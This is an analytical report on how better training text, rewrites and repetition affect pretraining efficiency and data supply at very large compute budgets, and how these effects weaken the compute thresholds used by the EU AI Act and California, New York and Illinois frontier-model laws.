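*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, measured the effects of training data and training recipes separately. The researchers chose one public corpus and one public recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one had a compute multiplier of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe (GPT-2's) with the 2025 one had a multiplier of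 3.7.

These two gains overlap considerably. If they were independent, changing both the text and the recipe would give a gain of about 44-fold, but the reported joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only 15-fold over six years. On a logarithmic scale, text accounts for 92 percent of the joint gain if it changes first, but 52 percent if the recipe changes first. Text therefore seems to have contributed more than half of the gain, though how much more is uncertain.

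The researchers describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a corpus effect and a recipe effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores at one budget. The gains may still not be independent when measured in compute, since the compute needed to gain one more point depends on the starting score.

The result may also not hold for large models. The researchers point out that small models benefit more from careful filtering, and that many recipe changes only help at larger scale, for example by keeping training stable.

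Gundlach and colleagues emphasize algorithms instead. They extrapolated small experiments to 10^23 FLOP and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, which nearly all current language models use. The other was the move from Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's.

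The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because each leaves out the factor that mattered most in the other. The corpus experiment started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it did not measure the gain from adopting that architecture. Gundlach and colleagues found an estimate in earlier literature that data contributed a gain of at most 3-fold, but they considered it highly uncertain and left it out of their total.

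Their results also suggest that some apparent progress over time comes from growing compute budgets. In their experiments, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If better text also helps more at larger budgets, a forecaster who extends a yearly rate of progress will be wrong whenever compute growth speeds up or slows down.

MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 models that separates the effects of compute, progress shared across the field and advantages specific to one company. The study doesn't isolate the effect of better text, which could count as shared progress if the text is public or as a company advantage if it isn't.

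### Why falling prices do not measure better text

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen faster than most estimates of training efficiency suggest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates the decline at 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

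Better text can't explain all of this, because the cost of using a model, which Roodman and Bye measured, also depends on chips, software and profit margins. The price of achieving a given score falls by 66 percent a quarter just after a model first reaches it, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

Overtraining lowers the price too, without any change in the quality of the text, because a smaller model can then reach the same loss.

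*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove some of these influences by dividing out the fall in hardware prices and looking only at open models, which limits the effect of competition. This left a gain of about 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that this closely matches two estimates from other sources. The match is weak confirmation because the 3-fold figure measures the cost of running models, while Epoch AI's estimate measures the compute needed to train them. The 3-fold gain also still combines the effects of better text, better algorithms and smaller models.

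### Runs of 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP

According to Gundlach and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, training compute would take about four years to grow from the budget of Llama 3.1 405B to 10^28 FLOP, and another 20 months to reach 10^29.

If r is the ratio of tokens to parameters, then N = D/r, and C = 6ND gives

D = √(rC/6).

A budget of 10^28 FLOP requires about 183 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 129 trillion at 10 tokens per parameter, the ratio in Apple's experiments. The next table assumes that the developer has 30 trillion filtered tokens. The last column is the critical epoch count from Chai and Xiong, at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one.

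| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | Parameters (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Epochs | Critical epoch count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 20 | 9.1 | 183 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| 10^28 | 10 | 12.9 | 129 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 10^29 | 20 | 28.9 | 577 | 19.2 | 5.5 |
| 10^29 | 10 | 40.8 | 408 | 13.6 | 4.7 |

At 10^28 FLOP, the run is slightly above the critical count with the higher ratio and slightly below it with the lower one. These differences are too small to mean much, because Chai and Xiong fitted their formula to models with at most 361 million parameters, and the smallest model in the table is 25,000 times that size. At 10^29 FLOP, both runs are at about three times the critical count, so they would still exceed it if the formula were off by a factor of two.

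The compute lost to repeating text is just as uncertain. The following figures, for 20 tokens per parameter and the corrected Chinchilla constants, give the compute that would reach the same loss with fresh text. They compare the effective-token formula of Muennighoff and colleagues with the overfitting penalty of Lovelace and colleagues, using the smaller of the penalty's two fitted constants for standard training.

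| Compute used (FLOP) | Equivalent with effective tokens | Equivalent with overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 8.8 × 10^27 | 4.3 × 10^27 |
| 10^29 | 6.1 × 10^28 | 5.8 × 10^25 |

The formulas differ by a factor of two at 10^28 FLOP and by a factor of a thousand at 10^29 FLOP. Under the second formula, the larger run would produce a much worse model than the smaller one, so no developer would knowingly train that way. Better options would be to make fewer passes with a larger model, use stronger weight decay, add rewrites or find more text.

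A looser filter would supply more text, but the estimated stock of public human text is only about 300 trillion tokens. That is enough for either run at 10^28 FLOP without repetition, but not for either run at 10^29. Overtraining would cause a shortage at lower compute. At 200 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^28 FLOP needs 577 trillion tokens.

### A steady trend, a slowdown or a break

Some forecasters treat better text as one of several sources of steady progress. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling the key to AI progress, with data and algorithms as other important factors. Its *Impact report 2025* says the possible bottlenecks Epoch AI examined are all likely to be surmountable. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of notes for an update to the AI 2027 timelines forecast, starts from measured yearly gains in efficiency. On this view, efficiency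 should keep improving at a similar rate even if filtering adds little more, because other improvements will replace it.

Others see a risk that pretraining progress will slow. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* points out that developers can improve a fixed stock of web text only so far. If synthetic text can't extend that stock, the main source of pretraining gains would run out, and scores at a given budget would rise more slowly. The researchers have no particular evidence that this will happen. They also mention Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many ways of improving a corpus, which might speed up progress instead.

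A third possibility is that synthetic data and reinforcement learning will replace human text as the main source of progress. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks, so it depends more on tasks and ways to check answers than on web pages. If this happens, scores should rise faster than the old trend, and pretraining compute should become a worse predictor of them.

Benchmark results up to late 2026 fit this third prediction best. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, scored about 137. Two years of growth at the faster rate would bring that to 165, close to GPT-6 Astra's 166, while the slower rate would bring it to 149. OpenAI also used less training compute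 for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

The index shows no general slowdown, but gains from reinforcement learning could be offsetting one in pretraining. Outsiders can't check this for the leading closed models. The shortage of text may also not have begun yet. The largest training corpus among the released models discussed earlier has 45 trillion tokens, about a quarter of what a 10^28 FLOP run would need at 20 tokens per parameter.

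## Compute thresholds in law when text improves

The European Union and three US states use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. Their thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training, regardless of text quality, so better text lets developers build more capable models without crossing them. EU regulators can correct for this by classifying an individual model according to its capabilities, but the state laws have no such procedure.

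### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, the first legal compute threshold was in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked. The current thresholds come from the EU and US state legislatures.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold of 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses a systemic risk to health, safety, rights or society. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as an indicator of whether a model is general-purpose.

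*California SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In all three, the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish a short transparency report, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

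| Law | Threshold | Revenue criterion | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and attack | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for the full duties | Incident reports within 15 days; large companies also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
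| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million for the full duties | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours; large companies also file a disclosure statement | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million for the full duties | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large companies | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The revenue criterion can only reduce a company's duties. These laws do not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable the model is or however large the company that trained it.

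### What counts as training compute

The EU's definition of training compute is broader than the one in the three state laws. As a general rule, the Commission asks developers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and its guidelines cover many particular cases. The state laws share a single sentence that includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

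| Compute used for | EU guidelines | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Included | Included |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Writing synthetic text that stays private | Included | Not mentioned |
| Writing synthetic text that is publicly available | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model in distillation | Not required | Not mentioned |
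| Evaluations and failed experiments | Not required | Not mentioned |

The EU compute total includes the compute used to generate private synthetic text, even text that the developer threw away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission exempts public synthetic text because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

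It is unclear whether the state compute totals include the compute used to generate synthetic text. A regulator could argue that a model trained on rewrites "was trained using" the compute that produced them. A developer could answer that generating text is neither a training run nor a modification of a model.

Filtering can give a developer a large compute multiplier while adding almost nothing to the compute counted under any of these rules. A classifier with 100 million parameters needs about 6 × 10^21 FLOP to rate 30 trillion tokens, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold.

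The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent, a small error compared with the effect that better text can have.

### A student model trained on rewrites

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Half of those tokens are rewrites by a model with 100 billion parameters, which was trained on 20 trillion tokens. As in the earlier formula, each rewritten token takes four operations per parameter of the rewriter.

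- Training the student takes 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Rewriting takes 4 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Training the rewriter took 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The total depends on which of these the law includes and on how many rewrites the developer discards.

| Compute included | Total if the developer uses every rewrite (FLOP) | Total if it discards half (FLOP) |
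|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Student's training and rewriting | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Student's training, rewriting and rewriter's training | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |

The student is above the EU threshold if the rewrites stay private, but below it if they are public and the developer leaves them out of the compute total, as the rules allow. The guidelines exempt the training of a "parent" model used in distillation. They don't mention rewriters by name, but if a rewriter counts as a parent, the totals in the last row have no legal effect.

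With ten times as much compute at every stage, the same problem arises at the state threshold. The student's training would take 7.2 × 10^25 operations and the rewriting another 8.0 × 10^25, so the student would be a frontier model only if the rewriting counts toward the total.

Counting the compute used for rewriting makes less difference when the rewriter is small. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, a rewriter with 8 billion parameters did as well as one with 70 billion. Using the smaller model would cut the rewriting compute to 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's total would then be 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, even with private rewrites.

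The compute used for rewriting is also a poor guide to how much the rewrites improve a model. In the largest runs by Roberts and colleagues, rewriting took little compute compared with training but considerably lowered the loss. Counting the compute used to generate synthetic text closes a loophole for developers who use large generators, but it doesn't measure how much more capable the text makes the model trained on it.

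The rewriter's training might matter in another way if the same company made both models. The Commission treats everything a company does to a model after its large pretraining run, including distillation, as part of the same model's life. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) takes this to mean that a smaller variant counts as general-purpose if the original did. But the guidelines also exempt the parent's training compute, even when the parent and the student are legally the same model. The student in the example had its own pretraining run, so it is presumably a new model. The answer is less clear for a student distilled directly from an existing model. Because the guidelines are not binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it.

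New York's original law had a separate test for such students. As A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains, it covered a smaller model trained using a frontier model or its output, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The student's own training did not have to reach 10^26 operations. The legislature dropped this test in 2026, along with a requirement that a frontier model's compute cost more than $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

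### Capable models below the threshold

If better text has a compute multiplier of 4, a model trained on it with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP matches an older model trained with 10^25. The EU presumption applies above 10^25 FLOP, so it covers a model trained on the better text only once that model matches an older one trained with 4 × 10^25. The compute used to train notable models has recently grown 4.1-fold a year, so this fourfold difference equals about one year of growth.

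A multiplier of 4 is plausible but not well established at this scale. Apple's best text selection achieved a slightly larger multiplier on the benchmarks it targeted, but in much smaller runs, and the gain varied widely between tests.

This variation matters because the laws are meant to prevent particular kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. A corpus rich in relevant text could make a model much more capable in one of these areas while barely changing its average score. A developer can also remove dangerous material and train a safer model with the same compute. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists training data characteristics among the factors that affect risk independently of compute.

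Better text might also affect the EU and state thresholds by different amounts. For example, suppose a new filter lowers the loss floor by 0.02. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model trained on the filtered text would need 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to match an older one trained with 10^25, and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to match an older one trained with 10^26. To catch models with the same loss as before, the EU would have to divide its threshold by 2.9 and the states theirs by 4.7.

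A change in the best tokens-per-parameter ratio has much less effect. Even a fourfold error in the ratio wastes only about 16 percent of the compute, so legislators have little reason to adjust thresholds when the best ratio changes.

### Weak models above the threshold

Repeated tokens take as much compute as new ones and count fully towards the legal total. In an extreme case from the Commission's guidelines, a developer trained an unnamed model with 2.6 billion parameters for 164 epochs on 61 billion tokens. This took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to reach the indicator for a general-purpose model.

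Under the effective-token formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, repeating a dataset any number of times is worth at most 16.4 times its size in fresh text. The unnamed model's 10 trillion training tokens would be worth at most about 1 trillion fresh tokens. A model of the same size trained on fresh text could have reached the same loss with about a tenth of the compute, well below 10^23 FLOP. The estimate is rough, because the formula was fitted to web text and the Commission doesn't describe the text this model used.

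The same error could occur at 10^25 FLOP. Training a model with 200 billion parameters for 100 passes over 100 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The best model trained on fresh text could match its loss with 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, according to the same formula and the corrected Chinchilla constants. If repetition also causes overfitting, as Lovelace and colleagues found, the model trained on repeated text would be even weaker.

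Few developers would make such a choice on purpose, but many overtrain their models to make them cheaper to run. In the earlier example, training on 1,300 tokens per parameter took 4.5 times the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best split. A model overtrained this much could cross the EU threshold while only matching the loss of a compute-optimal model trained with about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It might still deserve attention, because its low running cost can help it reach more users.

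A false alarm is less serious for these models in the EU, because a developer can present evidence that a model above the threshold doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission accepts measured or forecast benchmark results and advises developers to describe how they selected and processed their data. However, the duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and the developer has to supply the evidence.

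### Errors that have nothing to do with text

Better text is only one reason a model can be more capable than its training compute suggests. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) cite estimates that fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other improvements after pretraining can raise capabilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They put fine-tuning compute at around 1 percent of pretraining compute, and at most about 14 percent in the language-model cases they knew of. As with rewriting text, a developer can add little compute to the total and still get a large gain.

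A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This uses compute at run time, each time someone uses the model, and none of it counts as training. A trained model's capability therefore depends partly on how long its operator lets it reason. Changing the rules on synthetic text would not address this, because the gain would be there even if the model had been trained on ordinary web pages.

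The two causes can overlap. If a developer has a model reason at length about mathematical problems and then trains another model on the solutions, the reasoning becomes synthetic text. In the EU, the compute used to generate that text counts towards the second model's total, unless the text is public.

To separate the effect of the training text from that of extra reasoning, researchers would have to compare otherwise identical models trained on old and new text, first without extra reasoning and then with it. They can rarely do this with released models, because developers tend to change the architecture along with the text, as DeepSeek did for V4.1-Flash.

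The estimated pretraining compute of DeepSeek's larger model, V4-Pro, is 3 percent below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If later training or generating private synthetic text took more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP, counting that compute would put the model above the threshold.

### The case for and against compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Training compute correlates with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning the details of the model. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares small companies. No other measure they considered had all of these advantages.

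One proposal is that compute should determine which models are examined, but not which safety measures a developer must take. A model that crosses the threshold would undergo evaluations and a risk assessment, and regulators would base the final requirements on the results. If a weak model crosses the threshold, the main harm is some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody may test it. Better text is therefore a bigger concern than overused text, since it can let a dangerous model stay below the threshold.

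Heim and Koessler's argument that compute thresholds are hard to evade assumes that the training text stays the same. They reason that, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model. But a developer who also switches to better text can use less compute without losing capability. Heim and Koessler do recognize that training is becoming more efficient, and they expect this to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk.

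They also recommend counting only the main pretraining run. They argue that existing scaling laws are based on pretraining compute, and that fine-tuning adds little and is impractical to measure because many downstream developers fine-tune the same model. These arguments don't apply well to synthetic text. In the student example, rewriting took more compute than training, and the developer could measure it before the main run began. The Commission's rule seems better on this question.

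Cohere, an AI company, argues that the link between compute and risk is too weak to justify current thresholds. Its paper draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, then head of the company's research lab. Cohere cites evidence that removing duplicates, pruning the training data and distilling from stronger models can improve a model without more training compute. It also warns that developers could manipulate the compute count and that regulators could spend their time on the wrong models.

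The evidence on filtering and rewriting supports Cohere's point about data quality. Its comparisons of released models are less convincing because they use parameter counts instead of compute. Cohere notes that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, but Meta trained that Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the difference in compute is much smaller than the difference in size. Cohere also wrote that no existing model was likely to reach the thresholds, but Llama 3.1 405B, which came out the same month, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU threshold.

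Heim and Koessler respond that Hooker raises relevant problems but misdescribes how existing laws use thresholds. Crossing the EU threshold, for example, mainly creates duties to investigate and manage risks, and doesn't lead to a ban.

The Institute for Law and AI takes a position between the two. It treats a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and argues that any law that uses one needs a way to update the number. Its article cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a fixed threshold would be off by a factor of four after 18 months, even without a separate gain from better text.

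An error of that size is serious for models near the threshold but small compared with the range of compute that developers use to train models. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP uses a hundredth of the EU threshold's compute, and even with a fourfold multiplier it would be far less capable than a typical model at the threshold. Compute therefore remains useful for excluding most small models, as Heim and Koessler argue, but Cohere is right that a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as text improves.

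### Updating the number

A regulator could respond to better text by lowering the threshold. Dividing the EU threshold by four would cover the model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on better text. It would also cover every model trained with that much compute on ordinary text, including many that are much less capable.

Heim and Koessler see more efficient training as a reason to lower thresholds. But they think a regulator may want to raise a threshold if models just above it turn out to pose little risk, or if falling costs bring many small companies within its scope.

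Lawmakers could instead base thresholds on effective compute, which Heim and Koessler consider a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. Changes in training text add to the difficulty, because the compute multiplier for a new corpus depends on the test and the scale. A developer could report the gain on one benchmark and omit a larger gain on another.

The Commission can change the EU threshold or add other indicators through delegated acts, which are rules the AI Act empowers it to adopt. The states rely on recommendations to their legislatures. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. New York's reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

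California's law directs the department to favor definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. Compute meets these criteria well, but a measure of text quality would meet them poorly. The governor vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have let a new state body set the compute threshold from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

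A threshold can also depend on the type of training data. The revoked US executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences, as Cohere notes. Regulators could set lower thresholds for other specialized corpora. Lower thresholds would help with dangerous subjects but not with general improvements in web text, where no clear line separates good text from ordinary text.

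### Testing models or regulating companies

Capability tests account for better text most directly, because they measure what a model can do regardless of how it learned to do it. They can also capture the effect of reasoning at run time, if the testers give the model enough time. But before training, a developer can only forecast the test results, whereas it can calculate the planned compute.

Developers can choose training text that raises benchmark scores, so regulators would need tests that are hard to train for, and separate tests for dangerous capabilities.

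EU law already considers capability as well as compute. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This could cover a small model trained on exceptionally good text. But its developer has no duty to notify the Commission merely because the text is good, so the Commission or the panel would first have to notice the model.

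The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2, 2026. At the state level, by contrast, New York dropped its distillation test, which would have covered some student models below 10^26 operations, and adopted California's definition. Illinois added independent audits, but only for large companies that have already crossed the same threshold.

A law could also apply to companies instead of individual models. At present, a company with frontier models has to apply its safety framework only to those models. If the framework also had to cover the company's other general-purpose models, the law would reach a highly efficient model trained with less compute, and regulators would not have to measure the quality of its training text.

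This would leave out small companies, which may benefit the most from better text. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.
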